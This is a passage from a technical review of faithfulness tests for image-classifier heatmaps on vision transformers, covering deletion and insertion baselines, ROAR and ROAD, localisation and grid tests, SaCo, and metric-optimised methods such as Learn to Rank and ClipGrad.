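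Picard and colleagues prove that with a black baseline, the best ranking for any linear model orders pixels by w_i x_i, the weight times the pixel value. Integrated Gradients, occlusion, RISE and the product of gradient and input all produce this ranking. For a baseline that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel, they conclude that the best ranking is by w_i alone, as given by the plain gradient. This second proof seems to have a sign error. Noise with a mean of ½ adds w_i/2 to the output on average, so removing the pixels with the largest weights first raises the output fastest, and the reverse order gives the lowest (best) deletion score. Their main conclusion still holds, since the best ranking still depends on the baseline.

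On ResNet-50, insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings, but Picard and colleagues don't consider this a strength. They measured how unusual each altered image was for the model by its distance from the nearest training image in the model's internal features. About 80% of the insertion score came from highly unusual images, while most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. They suspect that a method scores best on insertion by making the image no longer highly unusual in the fewest steps, largely regardless of the baseline.

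*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for a similar reason, because deletion starts from the real photograph. The paper also observes that spread-out maps do better at insertion, where they add useful secondary information early, and suggests this is why RISE does well on that test. Removing the least important patches first doesn't avoid the problem if the test runs to the end, because it produces the same images as insertion with the same baseline, in reverse order.

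Picard and colleagues also tested a pretrained ViT with 16×16-pixel patches, using nine baselines and 6,000 heatmaps. Deletion was as unreliable as on ResNet-50. Insertion was slightly more stable than deletion, but it depended on the baseline more than it had on ResNet-50, which they attribute to the model's architecture and training. Because they replaced pixels rather than dropping tokens, the results aren't evidence against token dropping. The results do show that a transformer's lower missingness bias isn't enough to make pixel-based rankings stable.

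Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't solve the problem either. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) proposed this difference, called symmetric relevance gain, to make rankings more consistent. Picard and colleagues computed it for 12 methods and ten baselines on ResNet-50 and found that the ranking still changed with the baseline. They think the 2024 rankings looked stable because the baselines used there left too much information in the image. The same problem affects several comparisons of transformer heatmaps described above that use the difference, including those for TIS, GradSkip and CAAP.

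### A baseline made for one model

Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes information but still produces images that are normal for the model. Of the existing baselines they tested, those that removed more information also made the images more unusual. Many weren't neutral either, since ResNet-50 often predicted some class with high confidence when given an image consisting only of the baseline.

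Filling the gap with a generative model doesn't meet both requirements either. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap highlights the snow, the deletion test removes it, and the generative model uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with new snow. The class score stays high, so the faithful heatmap scores badly. In another of their examples, a random mask and a more structured one produced such similar reconstructions that they got the same deletion score.

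The proposed remedy is to compute a baseline image for each model. Let g(x) be the numbers that the model passes to its final linear layer for image x. If they are all zero, the class logits consist only of that layer's constants, so the image contributes no evidence for any class. To keep the image from looking like pure noise, Picard and colleagues describe it by its spatial frequencies. They fix the strength r of each frequency at its average in the dataset and adjust only the phases φ, which determine where the patterns lie:

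$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_\varphi \left\| g\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\right\|^2$$

Here F⁻¹ turns the frequencies back into an image. The images differed greatly between models, which supports the view that no single colour is neutral for all of them. In the ResNet-50 experiments, the new baseline struck a better balance than existing ones between removing information and keeping the images close to the training data.

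It is less clear that the new baseline leads to better rankings, because Picard and colleagues report no ranking of attribution methods with it. An image that is neutral as a whole may also stop being neutral when a test pastes only a few of its patches into a photograph. In DeiT, the vector that reaches the classifier usually can't be zero, because layer normalisation gives it a fixed spread before applying a learned scale and shift. The optimisation can make this vector small, but some evidence for or against the classes will remain.

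### Retraining after removal

If a classifier reacts strangely to images with holes, one can train it on such images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call this ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute a heatmap for every training and test image and replace the highest-scored pixels with the dataset's mean colour. They then train a network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy suggests that the heatmap found the informative pixels.

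Much of the drop in an ordinary deletion curve can come from the damage that removing pixels does to the image, whichever pixels are removed. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68% on intact images, and removing a random 90% of the pixels reduced it to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still there. With retraining, common methods such as Integrated Gradients did no better than random rankings. Only two methods, both of which combine gradients from noisy copies of the image, clearly did better.

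Hooker and colleagues also made artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell fairly quickly even though the first features removed were useless, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones were left to remove.

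ROAR takes a lot of compute, because Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every method and removal level, and it doesn't test the original model. Suppose a faithful heatmap for the both-parts classifier ranks the head first, and ROAR removes the head from every photograph. The original classifier's score would fall from 0.9 to 0.2, but a new network could learn to recognise birds by their wings. Its accuracy would hardly change, so the correct heatmap would score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all redundant evidence is gone, which is one reason they test several removal levels. This helps reveal redundancy in the data, but it doesn't show which part the original model relied on. Gevaert and colleagues leave ROAR out of their benchmark for this reason.

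Retraining also lets the network learn from the shape of the holes. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions the positions of missing pixels as a possible clue. If a good heatmap always outlines the bird, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the retrained network may recognise the bird from that shape.

### Making the holes harder to see

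*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained a network only on black-and-white masks showing which pixels would be removed according to a heatmap. For one method, the masks revealed enough about the class for the network to reach almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images.

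Their alternative, ROAD, or "remove and debias", fills the holes so that a network can't easily find them. It treats every missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x$$

The first sum covers the four pixels that share an edge with the missing one, and the second covers the four that touch it at a corner. When neighbouring pixels are missing, their equations depend on each other, so ROAD solves them together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages.

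Rong and colleagues compared how eight gradient-based methods ranked under different versions of the test. A rank correlation of 1 means two versions give identical rankings, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Versions compared | Mean colour | Noisy filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
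| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When the removed parts of an image were filled with the mean colour, changing the order of removal could completely change which method scored best. Filling them with noisy values made the results much more consistent, and retraining then made so little difference that ROAD omits it. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR, and it tests the original model rather than a retrained one.

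Agreement between tests doesn't prove that they are right, though. ROAD fills in removed pixels using the surrounding ones, so it can put some of the removed evidence back. If a heatmap highlights part of a uniform snowfield, for example, ROAD replaces that part with something close to snow, which is a simpler form of the husky problem. Rong and colleagues report that experiments on Food-101, a large collection of high-resolution photographs, support their CIFAR-10 results, but their test ranks single pixels. Removing 16×16-pixel patches from a photograph for DeiT leaves much larger gaps to fill, and the smooth areas this creates may be easy to recognise.

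Both ROAR and ROAD also reward blurry heatmaps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) tested the effect of blurring finished heatmaps without using the model or the image. This blurring can't add information about how the model works, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81. This is probably because pixels removed according to a blurry map form connected regions, which are harder to reconstruct than scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, networks retrained with half the pixels removed at random still reached 71% accuracy, compared with 28% when the same share was removed as a single random rectangle.

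Blur matters when comparing transformer heatmaps because their resolutions vary widely. Interpolation already smooths a DeiT map that has one score per patch, while methods that trace relevance back to single pixels can produce much grainier maps. Song and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so the size of the effect on DeiT is unknown. To rule out this effect, a comparison could average every map over the same 16×16 patches before ranking them.

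## What does it prove if the heatmap falls on the object?

Localisation tests compare the heatmap with an object that people marked, either with a rectangular box or with an exact outline, called a mask. They leave the image intact, so nobody has to decide what to put in place of missing patches. Because the tests need no further runs of the classifier, they take little compute, but they also don't measure how the classifier responds to a change in the image.

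### Ways to score the overlap

The pointing game looks only at the pixel with the highest score. It counts a hit if this pixel lies inside the marked region, and the result is the share of images with a hit. The energy pointing game uses the whole map. If A⁺(p) is the score of pixel p, with negative scores set to zero, and Ω is the marked region, then

$$\text{Energy} = \frac{\sum_{p\in\Omega} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)}$$

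Segmentation scores measure how closely the heatmap traces the object. Every pixel above some threshold counts as part of the object, and the test compares the result with the mask, for example by IoU, the overlap divided by the combined area. Izadi and colleagues vary the threshold and record what share of the highlighted pixels lies on the object and what share of the object is highlighted. They then do the same for the background with the map inverted.

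Small details can change these scores. Quantus, a software library for evaluating heatmaps, counts a hit in the pointing game if any of the pixels tied for the highest score lies inside the mask. If a DeiT map gives every pixel in a patch the same score, its top patch has 256 tied pixels, and a bird's tail that covers ten of them is enough for a hit. *Playing the network backward* (2026) corrected for this by averaging every map over the same 16×16-pixel cells, which brought the leading methods' scores closer together. Nishankar and colleagues also take absolute values before scoring, so strong evidence against a class counts in a map's favour if it lies on the object.

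### What a random map scores

In Nishankar and colleagues' 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the object's box covers 59% of the image on average. A randomly placed peak would therefore land inside the box about 59% of the time, so a random map should score about 0.59 in the pointing game. A method that scores 0.65 is only about 15% of the way from chance to a perfect score, since (0.65 − 0.59)/(1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.15.

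Masks are a stricter test than boxes because the objects themselves cover only 18% of the image on average. Suppose an object covers 18% of a photograph, its box covers 59%, and a heatmap spreads its scores evenly over the box. The heatmap gets perfect pointing and energy scores for the box, but only 0.18/0.59, or 31%, of its energy lies on the object. The gap is also large in practice. Grad-CAM on Swin-B has a pointing score of 1.00 with boxes and an energy score of 0.51 with masks.

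Photographers also tend to put the object near the middle. *READ* (2026), a study of heatmaps for video classifiers, tested a map that always highlights the centre. This map achieved substantial localisation scores, although it does not depend on the video, the model or the class. A localisation score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a centre map.

### A faithful map can miss the object

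A better baseline doesn't help if the classifier relies on something other than the object. Suppose people mark the head and wing in the four-patch image as the bird, and consider two new classifiers, one that uses only the head and one that uses only the branch:

| Classifier uses | Heatmap highlights | Faithful? | Pointing game | Energy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Head | Yes | Hit | 100% | 50% |
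| Branch | Branch | Yes | Miss | 0% | 0% |
| Branch | Head and wing | No | Hit | 100% | 100% |

Only the unfaithful map gets a perfect result. IoU penalises the faithful map of the head because it doesn't cover the whole bird. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also describes how a method can reach a perfect IoU by following the human annotation while the model relies on features outside it.

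*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) points to a brain tumour dataset in which earlier work predicted the tumour type from parts of the scan outside the tumour. So a heatmap confined to the tumour could leave out evidence that the classifier used. Some researchers train classifiers with a penalty for heatmap scores outside the marked region. According to the paper, even if this training concentrates the heatmap on the tumour, that doesn't establish that the tumour's pixels influence the prediction most.

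Overlap with the object is still informative if we know from another source that all the evidence lies there. Any score outside the object is then a mistake, although scores inside it may be wrong too. Overlap can also help check other tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains its heatmap method directly on deletion and insertion, and cites its good segmentation scores on a ViT as evidence that the maps aren't an artefact of this training. This is reasonable, because a map that merely exploited the classifier's reaction to holes in the image would be unlikely to follow the object's outline, but good segmentation scores don't show that the classifier used everything inside that outline.

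With ordinary photographs, one rarely knows where all the evidence lies. Researchers have therefore built images that control its location.

### Several photographs in one image

A grid test joins four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 image and computes a heatmap for one of the classes. The score is the share of the heatmap's positive total that falls in that class's tile. An even map scores 25%, or 11% in a 3×3 grid. Every tile contains an object, so a method that finds objects without distinguishing their classes has no advantage over an even map. Neither does a method that highlights the centre of a 2×2 grid.

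The test assumes that only one tile supports the class. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) tries to ensure this by using only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence. A photograph classified as a squirrel with that much confidence probably contains little evidence for a bird. But in one of the paper's grids, two tiles show different breeds of dog, and the second dog influences the network's score for the first dog's breed. A faithful map would have to highlight both dogs, which would lower its score on the test.

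Their stricter test, DiFull, removes this possibility by passing each tile through the network separately and giving it its own classifier, so no other tile can affect its score. Rao and colleagues also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners. Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole grid, so it highlighted both when it should have highlighted only one. This is a definite error, whereas a poor score in the ordinary grid test may reflect something the network actually does. However, DiFull can't show whether a map is right within the correct tile.

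Smoothing a heatmap can also raise its grid score. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in the wrong tile score 5 and −4. Only the 5 counts as positive mass, but averaging gives both pixels 0.5 and reduces the positive mass from 5 to 1. On VGG11, a convolutional network, strong blurring was enough to raise Integrated Gradients' score above Grad-CAM's. Rao and colleagues also found that apparent differences between some methods vanished when they computed all maps at the same layer.

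### Grid tests on transformers

Wróbel and colleagues ran the test on transformers with 500 grids of 2×2 photographs. In the main text, they describe the score as how often a map's strongest point falls on the object, but the formula in their appendix calculates the share of positive mass in the correct tile. DAVE's 63.5% on DeiT-B, given earlier as a pointing rate, is therefore a share of mass. The table compares grid scores with energy scores for ordinary photographs and boxes, all as percentages. DINO-B is a ViT trained on images without labels, with a linear classifier added afterwards.

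| Method | DeiT-B, grid | DeiT-B, box | DINO-B, grid | DINO-B, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 30.3 | 62.7 | 33.3 | 70.0 |
| LeGrad | 42.6 | 77.8 | 29.0 | 82.3 |
| AttnLRP | 54.6 | 68.2 | 37.5 | 76.0 |
| Transformer Attribution | 55.5 | 79.6 | 50.0 | 81.6 |
| DAVE | 63.5 | 82.2 | 51.3 | 83.4 |

On DINO-B, LeGrad scores almost as high as DAVE in the box test, but in the grid test it barely beats the 25% that an even map would score. Its maps evidently highlight objects without separating one class from another, which a box test on photographs with one main object can't detect. LeGrad may fail to separate classes because it applies the classifier to averaged tokens from every layer, while DINO-B's classifier was trained only on the final class token.

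Even DAVE places more than a third of its positive mass on the wrong tiles in DeiT-B. It is hard to say how much of this is DAVE's error, because tiling suits transformers less well than it suits convolutional networks.

Part of the problem is the size of the grids. Rao and colleagues could use grids of 448×448 pixels, but transformers with learned position vectors are built for a fixed input size. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023) therefore shrinks the grids to 224×224, which leaves each photograph 7×7 patches instead of 14×14. A model that was confident about the full-size photograph may be less confident about the smaller one. In Swin, the boundaries between photographs run through the middle row and column of the final 7×7 feature map, so 13 of its 49 cells cover more than one photograph.

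The larger problem is that every token in DeiT can attend to all four tiles from the first layer, whereas most units in the early layers of a convolutional network respond to a small area within one tile. The squirrel tile can then affect the score for "bird" without containing anything birdlike, because each token's attention weights have to add up to 1. Suppose the class token's exponentiated matches total 6 for the bird tile and 2 for the squirrel tile, and ignore the rest. The bird tile gets 75% of the attention. If the squirrel tile's total rises to 6, the bird tile gets only 50%.

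Tokens in the squirrel tile may also contain information about the bird by the later layers. A method that scores tokens at those layers could then correctly give a high score to a token in the wrong tile.

Blocking attention between tiles and giving each tile its own class token would adapt DiFull to DeiT. This would expose definite errors, but it would also remove the exchange of information between distant patches that a transformer heatmap is supposed to reflect.

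### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) control the evidence within a single object. They rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail on the same neutral body. Background objects, lighting and viewpoint varied at random. To remove a beak, they rendered the scene again without it, which left no hole in the image. They also removed up to five parts at random in half of the training images, so that a bird without wings would be within the classifier's training distribution.

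Unlike most localisation tests, this one checks whether the background matters. Hesse and colleagues' ViT-B/16 classified 98% of the test images correctly, and removing a background object almost never lowered the logit by as much as 5%. They then measured three properties of the heatmaps:

- Completeness combines several checks, including whether the highlighted parts alone preserve the prediction, whether removing them changes it, and whether irrelevant parts stay unhighlighted.
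- Correctness compares each part's total heatmap score with the drop in the logit when that part is missing. If ρ is the rank correlation between the two, the result is (1 + ρ)/2, so 0.5 means no relationship.
- Contrastivity uses two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird. The map for each species should favour its own pair, and guessing would score about 0.5.

For ViT-B/16, with higher values better throughout, the results were:

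| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Rollout | 0.81 | 0.76 | Not defined |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Transformer Attribution finds the relevant parts and separates the species well. But it is much less reliable at identifying which part matters most, since its correctness of 0.74 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.48. Grad-CAM's maps separate the species no better than guessing. Taking absolute values lowers the contrastivity of Integrated Gradients from 0.91 to 0.74, so the sign can carry considerable information.

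RISE and rollout have the highest correctness, but this may partly reflect the size of the parts. Hesse and colleagues add up all the scores within a part, so an even map would give large wings a higher total than small eyes. If the larger parts also affect the classifier more, such a map would score above 0.5 without containing any information about the classifier. The comparison includes no even map, so the size of this effect is unknown. The order of the top three is also uncertain, because the correctness of Integrated Gradients changed by 0.03 when the researchers trained the ViT a second time.

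The measured importance of a part is also not definitive. Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time, which they acknowledge treats the parts as if the model processed each separately. Interchangeable parts would therefore count as unimportant, as in the either-part classifier. One of the completeness checks can instead treat parts the classifier didn't use as important. A few parts are often enough to identify a species, and the check accepts whichever sufficient set best matches the heatmap.

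In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) point out that what a model uses may differ from what determines the label in the data, and that a heatmap should show what the model uses. They extend FunnyBirds to black-and-white silhouettes and time series, again measuring importance by removing parts. For tables, they lower one value slightly and measure how the output changes. They report significant limitations in the nine methods they tested, but their image classifier is a ResNet-50, not a vision transformer, and they gave KernelSHAP only 25 masked versions of each image. *ConEx* (2026) still uses the original FunnyBirds protocol.

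## Can an unfaithful heatmap score well?

A heatmap made of random numbers contains no information about the classifier, so a test of faithfulness should rank it below any method that works. Wu and colleagues compared such heatmaps with ten published methods on ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B, using ImageNet and two collections of smaller photographs. They assigned a separate random number to every pixel, then removed pixels in steps of 10% and computed four common scores. On some of these scores, the random maps beat Transformer Attribution, partial LRP and ATTCAT, another method that uses attention.

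The ranking also depended on the order of removal. Integrated Gradients ranked best on the three scores computed by removing the most important pixels first, and worst on the one computed by removing the least important pixels first.

A photograph of a linnet shows how a random heatmap can score about as well as one computed from the model. Removing 30% of the pixels lowered ViT-B's probability for "linnet" by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by Transformer Attribution, raw attention or random numbers. Most of the area under the curve comes from later steps, where the probabilities under the three rankings can hardly differ.

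The random map may also have an unfair advantage. Removing a random 30% of the pixels destroys about 77 of the 256 pixels in every patch, while removing the top 30% according to a heatmap with one score per patch leaves 70% of the patches untouched. The random map therefore probably scores well partly because scattered holes damage every patch. A map with one random score per patch would be a fairer control. When Covert, Kim and Lee hid whole patches in their tests of ViT-Shapley, the random order came last.

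### SaCo

Wu and colleagues blame the cumulative removal. By the time a test reaches the sky, the bird is already gone, so the curve doesn't show what the sky contributes by itself. Their own test, SaCo, removes each group of pixels separately:

1. Sort the pixels by score and divide them into K groups of equal size, normally ten.
2. Add up the scores in each group i to get s_i.
3. Replace only that group with the image's mean colour, and record the drop D_i in the probability of the predicted class.
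4. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score also causes a drop at least as large, add the difference between their scores to the total. Otherwise, subtract it.
5. Divide the total by the sum of all these differences.

In symbols, with the groups in descending order of score,

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } D_i \ge D_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

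The result lies between −1 and 1. A random map should average about zero because half of its pairs are wrong, and it scored near zero in the experiments.

Suppose a heatmap of the four-patch image gives the head 0.6, the sky 0.3, the wing 0.1 and the branch 0, and each patch is one group. Hiding the head or the wing lowers the probability of "bird", while hiding the sky or the branch doesn't. Only the sky and the wing are in the wrong order. The score differences for the correctly ordered pairs add up to 1.8, and the difference for the wrong pair is 0.2, so F = (1.8 − 0.2)/2.0 = 0.8. If the map gave the sky 0.5 instead, the mistake would count for more and F would fall to 0.64.

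The scores are the same for the either-part and both-parts classifiers, although hiding the head causes a drop of 0.1 in one and 0.7 in the other. SaCo takes into account which drop is larger, but not by how much. A map with every pair in the right order gets a perfect 1, whatever the size of the gaps between its scores. SaCo therefore tests only part of Wu and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, which also covers the size of the differences.

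The following ImageNet scores are averages over the three models:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-MM | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
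| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

Attention maps score much higher with gradients. Multiplying last-layer attention by its gradient raised the score from 0.184 to 0.378, while combining all layers without gradients raised it only to 0.245. Grad-CAM's low score may be weak evidence about Grad-CAM in general, because Wu and colleagues followed the implementation of Chefer and colleagues, which treats attention heads as channels and had performed badly before.

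The number of groups changes the scores and the ranking. ATTCAT ranks sixth with five groups, behind even raw attention, but second with 20, almost level with Transformer-MM. Ten groups are still coarse for these models, since each contains about as many pixels as 20 patches.

SaCo also depends on a baseline, so a group that already has roughly the mean colour will seem unimportant however the model uses it. When K is 10, SaCo hides at most a tenth of the image at once, which keeps the altered images closer to normal photographs than those late in a deletion test. But because it removes each group separately, it shares leave-one-out's weakness. If the head and wing were completely interchangeable, hiding either one would change nothing, so the bird would seem as unimportant as the sky and SaCo's rule for ties would give every heatmap a perfect score.

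SaCo's image rankings correlate at only 0.18 to 0.22 with those of the four older scores, which correlate at 0.48 with one another on average. SaCo clearly measures something different, but this doesn't show that it measures faithfulness better, and a random map is an easy baseline to beat.

### Training on the test

A heatmap method can also be trained directly to score well. *Learn to Rank*, from April 2026, trains a network to produce heatmaps with low deletion scores and high insertion scores. The network uses fixed features from a large pretrained vision transformer, and training changes only the part that turns those features into a heatmap for a given class.

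Both tests depend on the order of the scores, which makes them hard to train on. A slight change to one score usually leaves the order as it was, so the gradient is zero. The method therefore replaces sorting with a soft assignment. It measures how close each score a_i is to each of N evenly spaced target values p_j,

$$L_{ij} = -(a_i - p_j)^2$$

and turns these numbers into a table whose rows and columns each add up to 1. An entry in the table states to what degree a region holds a certain rank. Adding up the first k ranks gives a soft mask for the top k regions, which changes smoothly with the scores.

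The paper acknowledges that training on single pixels could exploit weaknesses of the classifier, so its method ranks square regions 8 to 32 pixels wide, varies the grid at random, and penalises isolated peaks. At test time, the network can also take a few more training steps on the image it is explaining.

These results are for ViT-B on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, averaged over black, mean-coloured and blurred baselines. MDA searches for the best patch order separately for each image.

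| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to Rank, three extra steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.527 | 0.547 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | 1.167 |
| Learn to Rank | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 0.016 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 | 13.645 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.400 | 0.006 |

The paper defends the training signal as causal because it comes from the classifier's measured responses to changes in the image. Each change in the output did result from replacing part of the image. But the replacement also adds content, such as edges and flat areas, and training can't separate the effect of removing the bird from the effect of adding that content.

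The paper's method also had the best ROAD result on a subset of 5,000 images, 0.555 against 0.543 for TIS, although it was not trained on ROAD. ROAD still removes pixels, but it fills in the holes, which makes them harder to exploit than plain ones.

A more independent check uses a planted shortcut. The researchers fine-tuned a ViT-B on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses appeared with a small white circle, until it recognised all sunglasses that had the circle. They then applied a heatmap network trained for the original ViT-B to this model. The first maps highlighted ordinary features of the class, but the highlights moved to the circle within five extra training steps. Training on the test can therefore uncover evidence that was absent from the heatmap network's earlier training. The paper shows this in example images but gives no success rate.

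Another experiment in the paper casts more doubt on the test itself. A heatmap network trained only on ViT-B/32, which uses 32×32-pixel patches, scored 0.650 (insertion minus deletion) when the researchers evaluated its maps on ViT-B/16. MDA scored 0.624 with maps optimised for ViT-B/16. The paper's explanation, which may well be right, is that models that classify an image correctly tend to rely on similar parts of the object. Even so, a map made without using a model can outscore maps optimised for it, so a high score is weak evidence that a map shows what is particular to that model.

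### Drawing a class on a black image

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, deliberately pushed this kind of optimisation further. For each image, they optimise five nested masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the picture. With α for a mask, x for the image, R for the baseline and f_t for the logit of the class, each mask minimises

$$-f_t\big(\alpha \odot x + (1-\alpha)\odot R\big) + \beta\,\Big|\sum_p \alpha_p - \text{target area}\Big|$$

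The first term rewards a high class score, and the second keeps the mask at its intended size. The heatmap is the average of the five masks. Unlike *Learn to Rank*, this method works on single pixels and optimises only insertion.

On DeiT-Small, the method reached an insertion score of 0.844, compared with 0.596 for the best existing method tested. To find out where this score came from, Zhang and McMillan gave the method a black image and had it optimise masks for each of the 999 classes that DeiT-Small didn't already predict. The masked image made the model predict the requested class in 99.5% of cases.

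The black image in this test contained no evidence for a linnet. The mask supplied that evidence by drawing patterns in black and grey, which was possible because the baseline was the average colour of the training photographs. On a real photograph, an optimised mask can also raise the class score through its own shape. The resulting map would predict the results of the insertion test very well without showing what the model had used in the intact photograph.

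Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting, because the altered image reaches the same class through different internal features. Their remedy, ClipGrad, compares each activation in the masked image, h̃, with its value h in the intact one. As the gradient γ passes back through a layer, ClipGrad blocks any part of it that would push an activation further from its original value:

$$\tilde\gamma = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \gamma \le 0 \text{ and } \tilde h > h,\ \text{ or } \gamma > 0 \text{ and } \tilde h \le h \\ \gamma & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

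The optimisation moves against the gradient, so a negative γ raises the activation. Suppose an activation is 2 for the photograph and 1.5 for the masked image. ClipGrad allows changes that would raise the 1.5 and blocks changes that would lower it. It doesn't change the model's weights or forward pass. Zhang and McMillan apply the rule to the attention outputs of all 12 layers in DeiT-Small.

With this constraint, the black image produced the requested class only 0.1% of the time. The constraint also lowered the insertion score by about a quarter, from 0.844 to 0.609, which was still slightly higher than the score of every existing method in the comparison.

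### Is the original computation still in use?

The black-image test works only for methods that optimise an image, so it can't evaluate AttnLRP or LeGrad. Zhang and McMillan's other test applies to any heatmap. In a convolutional network, they start from the intact photograph and switch off channels near the output one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the class probability most, until the probability has halved. They then repeat the insertion test with the same channels switched off and compute

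$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the channels on}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the heatmap's score barely depends on the features that supported the original prediction. On two convolutional networks, the unconstrained maps had ratios of 0.793 and 0.822, while all other methods stayed below 0.46. Switching off the same number of random channels left the score almost intact, so the choice of channels mattered.

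For DeiT-Small, they hide patch tokens instead of channels. The insertion-minus-deletion column in this table is calculated from their scores. SLOC, a recent method, builds on the requirement that a heatmap's scores add up to the model's output.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | Ratio ρ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, no constraint | 0.844 | 0.184 | 0.660 | 0.453 |
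| Optimised, with ClipGrad | 0.609 | 0.165 | 0.444 | 0.397 |
| SLOC | 0.596 | 0.175 | 0.421 | 0.462 |
| AttnLRP | 0.518 | 0.061 | 0.457 | 0.467 |
| LeGrad | 0.489 | 0.170 | 0.319 | 0.370 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.488 | 0.171 | 0.317 | 0.364 |

The ratio separates the methods only weakly here. ClipGrad lowers it from 0.453 to 0.397, a small but statistically clear improvement, yet AttnLRP, which doesn't optimise the test, has a ratio of 0.467. Judged by the ratio alone, AttnLRP would be as suspect as maps that can show a linnet on a black image. The separation may be weak because hiding a token removes a place in the picture rather than a kind of feature. It removes part of the bird and part of any pattern drawn over it, so the score falls in either case.

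Subtracting the deletion score doesn't expose the unconstrained maps either. They lead that column by about 0.2.

The evidence for rerouting in DeiT-Small therefore comes mainly from the black images and a comparison of activations. In the last attention layer, the unconstrained maps produced activations with a cosine similarity of 0.826 to the original ones, compared with 0.858 to 0.871 for existing methods and 0.918 with ClipGrad. ClipGrad's higher similarity is unsurprising, though, because it directly restrains these activations.

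The checks can also disagree. On the convolutional network VGG16, a looser version of ClipGrad had an unremarkable ratio of 0.424 but produced the requested class from 95.2% of black images. A high ratio isn't always a fault, because a model with spare evidence, like the either-part classifier, can legitimately fall back on it. Zhang and McMillan concede that every insertion step changes the model's internal state, and that their measures rank methods without showing that any of them is faithful.

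Their comparison doesn't include *Learn to Rank*, whose larger regions and shared network leave less room for such patterns. Its good ROAD score also counts in its favour, since Zhang and McMillan expect ROAD's filling to limit rerouting. Running *Learn to Rank* on black images would take little compute and would show whether it produces these patterns.

### Randomising the weights

Another check changes the model and keeps the image the same. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compute a heatmap for a trained network, replace the network's weights with random ones, and compute the heatmap again. If the two maps look the same, the method can't be showing what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues usually randomise the weights in a cascade, from the layer nearest the output down to the input.

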